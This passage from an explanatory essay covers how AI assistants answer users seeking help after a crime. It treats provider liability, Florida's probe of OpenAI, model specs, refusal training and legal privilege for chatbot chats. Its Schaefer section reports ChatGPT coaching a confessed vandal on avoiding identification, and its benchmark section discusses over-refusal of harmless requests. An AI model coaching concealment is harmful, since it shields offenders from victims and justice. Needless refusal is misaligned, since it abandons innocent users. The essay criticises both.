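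### Who could be guilty

A person who helped conceal a crime with the necessary knowledge and intent could go to prison for it. The usual explanation for why a model can't is that it has no guilty mind. Sheppard (2026) argues in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* that existing criminal law can't apply to a chatbot, just as it can't apply to an animal or a young child, because a chatbot has no desire for the user to succeed. Part of the evidence is ChatGPT's statement that it forms no goals, which is weak support because developers could train a model to say the opposite.

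A simpler reason, which doesn't depend on what happens inside a model, is that the federal offences apply to "whoever" does certain things. US law defines that word to include individuals and companies, and software is neither. Sheppard would like the law to recognize a functional equivalent of a guilty mind, but leaves open who would then be punished and how.

In a 1909 railway case, the US Supreme Court held that a corporation can be liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, as Just Security recounts. But a model is not an employee, and it is unclear whether a criminal court would treat its replies as the company's acts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website chatbot, but that was a civil negligence claim, which did not require proof of criminal intent.

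Intent is probably the biggest obstacle to prosecuting a provider. Just Security compares two US cases in which companies served customers who were breaking the law. At Backpage, a classified advertising site, staff edited prostitution adverts and coached advertisers on getting past its moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial.

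A provider whose general-purpose assistant sometimes gives cleaning advice to a criminal looks much more like FedEx, while a company that designed and advertised an assistant for getting rid of evidence would look more like Backpage. The law firm Jones Walker takes a broader view and thinks developers could be liable for consciously ignoring clear risks. That may be right for crimes of recklessness, such as some forms of manslaughter, but ignoring risks wouldn't be enough for accessory after the fact, which requires the aim of hindering justice.

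A court would also have to decide whether a provider counts as knowing about a confession that its software has processed but no employee has read. If a reviewer then reads the conversation, the provider clearly knows, but prosecutors would still have to show that the provider meant to help the user escape.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida may be the first state to test some of this. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Uthmeier said ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person.

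Florida's theory in its criminal investigation of OpenAI rests on a law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal if someone commits or attempts it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The theory concerns help before or during a crime, but prosecutors also subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime".

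On 27 April, Uthmeier extended the investigation to the South Florida murders. Two of his prosecutors then joined the local team to examine whether ChatGPT was "an accomplice to murder", according to the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office's *State Attorney Suzy Lopez and Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier Announce Public* (2026). By the prosecution's dates, Abugharbieh asked about the dumpster before the students disappeared and about the iPhone afterwards. An answer to the iPhone question can't have contributed to murders that had already happened, so prosecutors would need a different offence, such as accessory after the fact. Even convicting OpenAI of aiding a murder might settle little about help with concealing one.

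In September, Uthmeier said his office was looking into what executives had known and how closely they were involved. He also called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that nobody had drafted the bill, but that penalties might include heavy fines, payments to victims and suspension of business in the state. Legislators won't consider it before March unless someone calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Uthmeier may want a new law because he doubts that existing law covers OpenAI, though he could think existing law adequate and still want a clearer one.

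Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil suit alleging that they hid serious risks from the public. The state filed the suit on 1 June and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). Winning the suit would not establish that OpenAI had committed a crime. Florida has announced no charges against the company or its staff in its criminal investigation, which CBS News described in September as ongoing.

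## Refusing to help conceal

Suppose the driver who hit a man and went home asks how to hide the dent. An assistant that answers only "I can't help with that" has given a full refusal, which offers neither what the user asked for nor an alternative. The assistant stays out of the cover-up, but the driver still doesn't know what to do about the man in the road and may decide that nobody will help.

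A partial refusal withholds help with concealment and answers the rest of the request. For example, if a driver has hit a man, the assistant can decline to discuss the dent in the car but still say that the man needs an ambulance now. Partial refusals are harder to write than full ones because the assistant has to separate the harmful part of a request from the harmless part. Some requests, such as one for a backdated receipt to support an alibi, have no harmless part.

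Either kind of refusal can come with an explanation. "It sounds as if you're covering up a crime" accuses the user, who may be an innocent tenant. "I don't help anyone keep evidence from the police" gives a reason without accusing anybody, and an innocent user can then clear up the misunderstanding. However, any explanation teaches a guilty user what to leave out next time.

### The Ryan Schaefer case

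Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him, got a lot of help. In the early hours of 28 August 2025, he left an off-campus party drunk and went to a car park at Missouri State University. According to court records cited by the radio station 97X, he arrived at 2:49 a.m. and stayed for more than half an hour. He damaged 17 vehicles, breaking windscreens, mirrors and wipers and denting bonnets.

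According to a police statement quoted in Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* (2025), he began the ChatGPT conversation at about 3:47 a.m., roughly ten minutes after the damage ended, and data from his phone placed the phone near the car park that night. The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* reports that in the chat he described smashing the windscreens of random cars, asked whether he would go to jail and added, "I got away w it last year".

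Police found the conversation after he handed over his phone and password. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage. A judge gave him five years' probation and 200 hours of community service, banned him from drinking while on probation and set a 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. curfew. *Chat GPT gives tips on how to get away with college vandalism* (Mark, 2026) reports these details in a repost of the start of an article by The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes police and court documents.

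For about a year, the public knew little about ChatGPT's side of the conversation. The police report summarized its replies as "tips about the potential outcome of getting caught", which could describe an ordinary answer about penalties. The Smoking Gun published its account of the transcript in September 2026. The 30-page log came out through a public records request. The extracts in Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) go well beyond penalties.

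The replies fall into three groups: moral comment, statements of legal rights, and advice on staying undetected. Some belong to more than one.

| What ChatGPT told Schaefer | Kind of reply | Does it belong in a careful answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing strangers' windscreens is "serious" | Moral comment | Yes, once |
| He should "seek help" | Moral comment, or concern for him | Yes |
| "You do not have to explain yourself" to the police | Legal right | Yes |
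| He shouldn't talk to the authorities without a lawyer | Legal right | Yes |
| He shouldn't admit anything if asked | Legal right, loosely worded | Only if it clearly means silence, not a false denial |
| He shouldn't tell anyone or post about it | Legal caution and avoiding detection | Only as legal caution |
| He should stay low key and keep away from the scene | Avoiding detection | No |
| He might escape if nobody identified him and no clear video existed | Avoiding detection | No |
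| Staying quietly at home improved his odds | Avoiding detection | No |

ChatGPT went wrong when it wrote, "Since you've already done it, what matters now is damage control". This meant the damage to Schaefer's prospects, although 17 people were about to find their cars wrecked. A careful reply could have told him that the damage to the cars was serious, that he might face a felony charge, and that he could stay silent and ask for a lawyer if the police came. It would have left out the advice about the scene and his odds. It could also have brought up paying the owners, which a lawyer could help him do without his writing out a confession first.

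The advice not to tell anyone is the hardest to classify. A defence lawyer would say much the same, because people who talk about a case tend to make it worse for themselves. It also isn't strictly help with concealment, since it makes no existing evidence harder to find. But a lawyer gives this advice to protect a client in a legal process. ChatGPT told Schaefer, "The less noise you make, the less likely anyone connects dots", which was advice on how to stop that process from starting.

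ChatGPT coached a man who had confessed to a crime on how to avoid being identified. When he wrote about an hour later that he was home, it reassured him that his apartment was "the safest place you could be". The Smoking Gun called ChatGPT "a digital accomplice after the fact". That seems too strong, since the advice mostly amounted to keeping quiet and the law can't treat software as an accomplice.

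ChatGPT's response didn't even serve the vandal well. *A Vandal Asked ChatGPT for Help with Damage Control* (Hayes, 2026) notes the irony that ChatGPT told him messages are evidence while he was typing messages that became evidence. The most useful thing ChatGPT could have said was that this conversation was also stored and that the police might read it. That warning would not have hidden anything he had already written, but advising him to delete the chat would have helped him conceal evidence.

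The case also suggests that moral comment is no substitute for a refusal. ChatGPT told Schaefer he had done something serious but still gave him the tips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

An earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models included the heading "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", which Mowshowitz lists in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the 2025 versions, the rule under this heading was that the model should not help users who express an intention to do something illicit, such as stealing or hurting someone.

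That wording fits planning much better than requests made after a crime. Schaefer had already committed his crime, so he wasn't announcing one. The rule would have applied if he had asked for help destroying evidence, because that is usually a new offence. But lying low isn't a crime, so a model reading the rule narrowly could conclude that advice on it was acceptable. The word "encourage" might have covered some of ChatGPT's reassurance, although it is a stretch to say that someone can encourage an act that is already over.

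OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version is based on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

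Being faithful to a user's intent conflicts with minimizing harm when the user asks for help after a crime. Faithfulness favours answering the user with the phone in the river, but if the phone is evidence, minimizing harm favours withholding the answer. The new Model Spec's main additions concern context, oversight and human agency rather than past crimes, so a model probably has to work out its reply from general principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An example about a user who has already committed a crime would have been more useful than most of them.

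Three of the changes do bear on aftermath requests:

- OpenAI added guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a user intends. If the user who scrubbed the room spent last week asking about removal vans, the innocent reading becomes much more likely. The guidance also warns against overgeneralizing, which matters for a user who once asked for help with a crime novel.
- Models may point out that a user could later regret something, such as sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat a prediction of regret as the user's decision. Someone about to throw away a bloodstained shirt in a panic is a good candidate for such a reminder, particularly if the shirt would support a claim of self-defence.
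- A model shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not clean up a crime scene therefore may not book a cleaner to do it.

Claude's constitution, which sets out Anthropic's rules for Claude and was published in January 2026, has no rule specifically for users who reveal a past crime. Its clearest example of illicit intent again involves a crime that hasn't happened yet. Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but should decline if the user wants to get into their grandmother's account and steal her money. For less obvious cases, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how much difference Claude's answer would make. Reversibility weighs against helping a user destroy evidence, because that is hard to undo.

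The constitution also suggests imagining that 1,000 people sent the same message and choosing the reply that would be best for all of them. In the scrubbed room example, if one such message in 1,000 follows a serious crime, as assumed earlier, a general cleaning checklist would help hundreds of tenants and give the one criminal almost nothing. Advice on removing traces of an injury would help that criminal a great deal, and the tenants wouldn't need it.

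The exercise gives a less clear answer for the phone in the river, because a woman hiding from a violent partner and a man hiding from the police may want the same fact. A reply that protects her could also help him avoid the police, and nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would be in each position.

Anthropic tells Claude to be open about declining. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer and pretend that it is the best it can do. This rules out intentionally giving bad cleaning advice to a suspected criminal, a tactic that would mostly deceive innocent people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence and against moralizing when nobody asked.

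Providers have their own reasons to want refusals. An earlier Model Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). Reports that ChatGPT coached a vandal are an example of that harm, whereas an unnecessary refusal to a tenant is unlikely to make the news. A company that considered only its reputation would therefore probably refuse too often. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) favor helping, at least in tone, by stating that the company assumes "the very best of our users".

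### Judging the answer instead of the request

For years, OpenAI mainly trained its models to sort requests into those to answer fully and those to refuse. Yuan and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, explain the weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Such a model has to guess the user's intent when a request's purpose is unclear, and if it guesses wrong, it either refuses an innocent user or fully answers a dangerous one.

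Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model may answer directly, give a safe and more general answer, or decline and suggest something else. During training, one score between 0 and 1 measures how safe the answer is under OpenAI's policies, and another measures how helpful it is. The reward multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A useful but dangerous answer therefore earns little, and so does a safe but useless one. Helpfulness includes serving the user's legitimate interests when the model can't do what they asked, so a good partial refusal can score well. With invented scores, four possible replies to "Is there any way they could know it was me" might look like this:

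| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Only tips on staying undetected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Legal rights and tips on staying undetected | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Legal rights, likely penalties and a suggestion to see a lawyer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The partial refusal in the last row gets the highest reward only because the scoring rates the tips as fairly unsafe. If the third reply scored 0.8 for safety, its reward would be 0.80 and training would favour something close to what ChatGPT told Schaefer. Somebody has to specify in the policy whether "stay low key" is harmful, because the formula doesn't determine this.

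Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, with an earlier model, o3, and ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods. Safe-completion training made answers safer, especially when a request could serve both good and bad purposes. It also made them more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks before Schaefer's conversation, but it is unclear which model he was using. If it was GPT-5, the policy behind the safety score may not have counted the tips as harmful. If it was an older model, its refusal training didn't prevent the tips either.

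Judging an answer to an aftermath request by its content alone is not enough, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on what has happened. "No, I think you've covered everything" is fine to say to a tenant but not to someone cleaning up after a killing. The context guidance in the 2026 Model Spec could help, since it directs the model to consider the user and the rest of the conversation. An assistant should use the content of an answer to set the outer limit on what it will say, and the context to narrow that limit when there is good reason.

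### What tests have measured

Most published tests use requests that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and recent models do well on them. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model gave harmless replies to more than 99% of single requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones. Very few requests for help after a crime are as clear as those in the tests.

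Harder tests use harmless requests that sound bad. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025), one of the largest, used language models to turn toxic requests into harmless ones that kept some of the alarming wording. It has 80,000 harmless requests, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones, and 600 toxic requests to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic requests generally rejected more harmless ones too. This is a reason to worry about the tenant, because training an assistant to refuse more cover-ups may well make it refuse more harmless requests about cleaning.

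AdvBench, a test set of about 500 harmful requests published in 2023, includes a request for instructions on getting away with a hit-and-run. The request mentions no frightened driver or injured man, so an outright refusal is a good answer. The same refusal would be a poor answer to a user who writes, "I hit a man with my car an hour ago and drove home. What do I do?"

Zheng and colleagues (2025) address the choice between full and partial refusals more directly in *Let Them Down Easy!* They asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Giving general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motive made almost no difference to these reactions. The nine models the researchers examined rarely gave such partial answers, and six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued them.

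These nine models were older than GPT-5, so newer ones may give partial answers more often. Someone who has just run a man over may also react quite differently from a study participant. An answer's popularity doesn't show that it is right, since Schaefer would probably have rated ChatGPT highly too.

None of these tests measures how assistants respond to requests for help after a crime. The results therefore leave at least three things unknown: how often models give advice on avoiding detection to users who have confessed, how often they refuse innocent users who sound guilty, and how often they ask about an injured person. The Schaefer log shows that serious failures can happen, but not how common they are.

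Researchers could build a useful test without much difficulty by writing several versions of each message, changing one detail at a time, such as a landlord's inspection or a missing flatmate. They could then check whether each reply stated legal rights, gave advice on avoiding detection or mentioned anyone who might be hurt. Invented messages are less of a problem here than in measuring how many users are guilty, because the test measures how the model responds to a given message. The test should include long conversations, since a model that gives a careful first reply may become less careful after the user changes the subject.

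### Objections to refusing

One objection is that refusal abandons people in a crisis. Schaefer was drunk and writing to a chatbot at four in the morning, and according to the police statement, his messages included violent remarks. A person in that state may be a danger to themselves or others, and "I can't help with that" gives them no reason to keep talking or to call anyone. This objection is strong against full refusals but much weaker against partial ones that offer help first. A frightened user may stop reading at the first "I can't", so the reply to the driver should mention an ambulance before it mentions the dent.

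Another objection is that refusals teach users to hide context. If an assistant refuses a user who mentions a missing flatmate but answers one who mentions a landlord, users will soon learn to mention a landlord. Some lies will succeed, and the assistant may also miss emergencies. A driver who has learned to say "a friend had a small accident" may leave out the injured man, and then the assistant won't know to suggest calling an ambulance.

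An assistant can reduce the incentive to lie by making its limits depend as little as possible on the user's story. If it gives nobody advice on removing traces of an injury, a user who makes up a story about a landlord gets only an ordinary cleaning checklist. Some answers would still depend on context, so some incentive would remain. But ignoring context altogether seems worse, because the assistant would then have to treat a user who had confessed to a killing exactly like a tenant.

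The objection that a search engine would supply the same information holds for some of what Schaefer asked. He could easily have looked up the penalty for property damage, and refusing to tell him would only have annoyed him.

Most of what ChatGPT gave Schaefer was more personal than that. When he insisted that nobody had proof against him, ChatGPT went through what might still identify him, such as surveillance footage or careless talk, and then told him how to behave. A web page on vandalism couldn't have provided advice based on what he had done that night or continued encouragement after he got home. The objection is a good reason to keep refusals narrow, but it doesn't justify personal coaching.

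### Partial refusals for the room and the phone

"I've scrubbed the whole room. Did I miss anything?" comes mostly from innocent people, so a reply should be useful to them. It might read:

> For a move-out clean, people often forget the oven, the extractor filter and the tops of cupboards. If someone was hurt in the room, call an ambulance if they still need one, and leave everything as it is now. I can't help remove anything the police might need to see.

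A tenant gets a checklist and spends a few seconds reading the part that doesn't apply. A user who has injured someone gets no help removing the traces but does get a reason to stop cleaning, which may preserve evidence and keep the user from committing another offence. The reply also contains no questions, so it doesn't invite a confession.

The assistant should change this reply as it learns more. If the user has already mentioned a landlord's inspection, the last two sentences are probably unnecessary and slightly insulting. If the user says the police have been asking about a missing flatmate, the assistant should drop the checklist, because even ordinary cleaning could destroy evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, a flagged message with that detail has about a 47% chance of following a serious crime, which is more than enough reason to withhold cleaning advice but no basis for an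 accusation.

The reply to "I threw the phone in the river. Can they still trace it to me?" has to refuse the question itself:

> If someone violent is looking for you, a domestic violence service can help you plan for your safety, including with phones and accounts. If you're in danger now, it's safest to call the emergency services. I can't help work out whether the police could trace a phone. If the police may be looking for you, it's best to speak to a defence lawyer before you do anything else, and to leave what happened out of this chat, because it is stored.

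This treats a woman in hiding worse than the reply about the room treats a tenant, because she has to contact somebody else to get her answer. If she explains that her former partner used to track her, the assistant can partly make up for this. A partner usually relies on a shared account, a family location service or an app installed on her phone, while the police can obtain records from the phone company. The assistant could therefore explain how to remove him from her accounts and secure her new phone. If the story were false, the user would have learned very little about avoiding the police.

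## Sending the user to a defence lawyer

The suggested reply about the phone in the river recommends a defence lawyer, which could be just a polite way to get rid of the user. The advice is useful only if a lawyer can do things for the user that an assistant can't, and it is acceptable only if those things don't include hiding evidence.

### What a lawyer can do

A client can usually tell a defence lawyer exactly what happened without creating new evidence for the police. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz explains that legal privilege lets people get advice without fearing that an opponent will use their words against them, and that it doesn't extend to chatbots. The driver's lawyer can therefore ask the questions that an assistant should avoid, such as how fast the driver was going and whether they had been drinking. The answers could change the advice, because a sober driver who hit a man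 running out from behind a van may have done nothing criminal until they drove away.

Lawyers can also deal with the authorities. If the police want to arrest the driver, a lawyer can often agree a time for the driver to surrender at the police station. This spares the driver an arrest at work or in front of the children, and a judge may take the surrender into account when deciding on bail. A lawyer can negotiate the charge, or get a prosecutor's written promise about how the prosecution may use what the client says in a meeting. The thief's lawyer could approach the old employer about repayment without naming the client at first.

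### Legal privilege and the crime-fraud exception

In US federal courts, a communication has attorney-client privilege if it meets three conditions, which Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, takes from an earlier appeal case:

- It is between a client and their lawyer.
- They intend it to be confidential, and they keep it so.
- Its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice.

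Privilege generally also covers someone who consults a lawyer but doesn't hire them, so the thief could ring a lawyer, dislike the advice and go no further. Bringing a friend to the meeting can destroy confidentiality.

Privilege covers what the client and lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. If the user tells a lawyer about the phone, prosecutors can't make the lawyer repeat the conversation, but they can still use the phone as evidence if police divers find it.

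The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or continue a crime or fraud. In *R v Cox and Railton* (1884), two men asked a solicitor how to keep property from someone who had won a libel judgment against one of them. The English court allowed the solicitor to testify about the conversation, even though he had not suspected a fraud.

The exception concerns ongoing or future crimes, so a confession to a past one remains privileged. The driver can safely tell a lawyer "I hit a man and drove home". A request for help inventing an alibi would not be privileged, because a false alibi is a new offence. If the scrubbed room is a crime scene, asking a lawyer "Did I miss anything?" to remove the last traces would probably fall within the exception too, but asking whether it is illegal to keep cleaning wouldn't.

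### What lawyers may not do with evidence

US states base their rules for lawyers largely on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes. Rule 3.4(a) forbids lawyers to unlawfully alter, destroy or conceal potential evidence, or to help anyone else do so. A lawyer can therefore tell the user who scrubbed the room that more cleaning could be a crime, and what the sentence might be, but can't help with the cleaning by pointing out a stain the user missed.

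Clients sometimes bring a lawyer physical evidence, and three American cases set out much of what happens then. In *State v. Olwell* (1964), a lawyer refused to give a coroner a knife he had obtained while representing a man suspected of a killing. The Washington Supreme Court overturned his contempt finding, but held that lawyers should not store criminal evidence for their clients. They may keep an item for a reasonable time to examine it, and must then give it to the prosecution without being asked. The prosecution should not let the jury learn that the item came from the defence lawyer, since that would reveal a confidential exchange.

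Richard Ryder went much further to protect a client suspected of robbing a bank, moving stolen money and a sawn-off shotgun from the client's safe deposit box into one of his own. He said he meant to return the money after the trial. In *In re Ryder* (1967), a federal court in Virginia suspended him for 18 months, finding that he had tried to break the chain of evidence linking the client to the robbery.

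In *People v. Meredith* (1981), a defendant told his lawyer that he had put a murdered man's wallet in a rubbish bin behind his house. The lawyer had an investigator bring it back, examined it and gave it to the police. The California Supreme Court allowed the investigator to testify about where the wallet had been, because the defence had made it impossible for the police to find it there themselves. If the investigator had only looked at the wallet and left it in the bin, his observation would have been privileged.

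Under these cases, a lawyer is a poor choice for anyone who wants evidence to disappear. Suppose the user with the phone tells a lawyer where in the river it is. The lawyer may keep that confidential and leave the phone there, which makes it no harder to find. If the lawyer has it retrieved, it must eventually go to the authorities, and the prosecution can probably prove where it was found.

Sending people to lawyers hurts some victims, because some users who would have confessed to the police will say nothing on a lawyer's advice, and some guilty people will go free. But the right to counsel in general has the same effect, and it exists partly because innocent people also make damaging statements when they are frightened. Lawyers can also break the rules, as Ryder did, though they risk their careers and possibly prosecution.

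### What US courts decided about chatbot conversations in 2026

Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman, had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. He already had lawyers, but without their suggesting it, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege because he had put information from them into Claude, had made the documents in order to talk to them and had later shared the contents with them.

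Rakoff rejected the claim on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He believed that no US court had decided the question before. He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated attorney-client privilege. He also found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, since Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations, trained Claude on them and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. Heppner did not make the documents privileged by showing them to his lawyers afterwards.

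Rakoff thought it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but admitted they hadn't asked him to use it. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer advise a client.

The court in Heppner's case stated in a footnote that even if some of what he typed had started out as privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. An assistant should therefore discourage users who already have a lawyer from pasting in the lawyer's emails and asking whether the advice is any good.

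Rakoff's argument about confidentiality is weaker than his point that Claude isn't a lawyer. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose data, yet clients email their lawyers without losing privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide, and raise the case of a defendant who uses an AI translator. Heppner was certainly doing more than translating, though. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision, treating a chatbot as something the user converses with.

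He also claimed protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for expected litigation. Rakoff rejected this too, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect their strategy. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called this part of the decision surprising, and most of the later disagreement between courts concerns it.

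On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT in her lawsuit, and the defendants wanted the material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, Patti reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that if uploading information to one waived protection, almost no modern drafting would keep it. But, as McGuireWoods points out, he didn't address attorney-client privilege, so he and Rakoff disagreed only on work product.

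Several courts have since protected AI conversations. The table draws on Charlotin's database of rulings and, for the two June decisions, on Jones Walker.

| Case, 2026 | Court | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, February | Federal, New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers | No privilege and no work product protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February | Federal, Michigan | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product protection |
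| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | Federal, Colorado | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protection possible, but he had to name any AI tool he used with confidential material |
| *Tym v. Cerno*, April | Federal, New Mexico | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protection possible, following *Morgan* |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, June | Texas Business Court | A principal of a company in a civil case | Work product protection |
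| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | New York state trial court | Litigant in a civil case | Court quashed a subpoena for the whole ChatGPT account |

Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes the federal split as one between criminal and civil cases. The wording of the rules probably explains some of the split, because the federal civil rule expressly protects material that a party prepares personally. The Texas decision goes further than the federal ones. According to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*, the person using ChatGPT was neither a lawyer nor representing himself, and the court, applying the Texas rule, considered *Heppner* irrelevant.

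None of these civil rulings would help the four users much. Work product protection requires litigation that is under way or expected, and nobody is yet pursuing the thief. The driver might expect a prosecution, but asking "What do I do?" is not really preparing for trial.

English users may not be protected either. In *Munir* (November 2025), the UK's Upper Tribunal warned lawyers that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT placed them in the public domain and waived privilege. This exaggerates how public a chat is, but a client who pastes in a solicitor's letter can't count on a later court to disagree.

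A jury found Heppner guilty of four charges in May 2026, including securities fraud and wire fraud. In October, the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, according to *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026). He has hired new lawyers and reportedly plans to appeal, which could let a higher court consider the privilege ruling.

### Sam Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

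In a July 2025 podcast quoted in Business Today's *Not covered under legal privilege* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, observed that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach without the privilege they would have with a professional. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. As exceptions, automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and the company might send the most critical risks, such as threats to life or plans to harm others, for human review.

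The historian Nils Gilman (2025) also supports an AI privilege. US federal law recognized a psychotherapist's privilege only in 1996, on the reasoning that the benefit of honest conversation is worth the occasional loss of evidence, and Gilman thinks the same reasoning now applies to AI. The criminal law blog post *Chatbot, The Snitch* (Simple Justice, 2025) replies that people don't censor themselves much anyway, and readily tell neighbours and garage mechanics things they would prefer to keep private. The court cases support this. Ryan Schaefer, for example, confessed to ChatGPT without any privilege, and it's hard to see how one would have made him more candid.

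Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, objects more broadly that existing privileges protect a trusting human relationship in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy, and that a privilege must be shown to bring a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. Chatbots don't fit this model, because a company can change its privacy terms and a chatbot has no professional licence to lose. Robbins also expects people to pass sensitive material through an AI system to claim privilege for it. He prefers laws that limit how long companies keep conversations and how they use them, with judges controlling access in serious cases.

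Robbins's argument from relationships would not persuade someone who thinks the law should value privacy for its own sake, or someone who has no professional to confide in. His worry that a privilege would shield companies is harder to answer. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of de-identified ChatGPT conversations in its dispute with The New York Times. A broad privilege might have helped the company resist, so Altman has a stake in the idea he advocates, though his concern for users may be sincere.

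Whether a privilege for chatbot conversations covered requests made after a crime would depend mostly on its exceptions. Altman's examples of exceptions all concern future danger to people or society, and none clearly covers a user who wants help destroying evidence of a past crime. Copying attorney-client privilege without its crime-fraud exception would give a chatbot user more protection than a lawyer's client has. If legislators included that exception, the thief's question would be privileged, but a request for a backdated receipt would not.

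A narrower privilege might cover only chats in a special "legal mode" or "therapy mode". Robbins doubts this would work, because courts would have to judge the purpose of billions of mixed conversations, and people would relabel their chats to gain protection.

Better technology could protect some conversations without any new privilege. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a provider generally can't hand over conversations it can't read. But copies may remain on the user's device, and the police often get chats from there.

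### Legal information and tactical advice

Many people can use legal information before they reach a lawyer, and some never reach one. An assistant needs a way to give them this information without planning their defence. A reasonable test is whether it would give a law student the same answer to the same question.

| Subject | General legal information | Tactical advice on a particular crime |
|---|---|---|
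| Police questions | A US suspect can decline to answer and ask for a lawyer | Which of the night's events to mention |
| The charge | What prosecutors must prove for theft | Whether they could prove this theft |
| Time limits | How long prosecutors usually have to bring a charge | Whether this user is now safe |
| Evidence | Destroying it can be a separate crime | What the police are likely to find |

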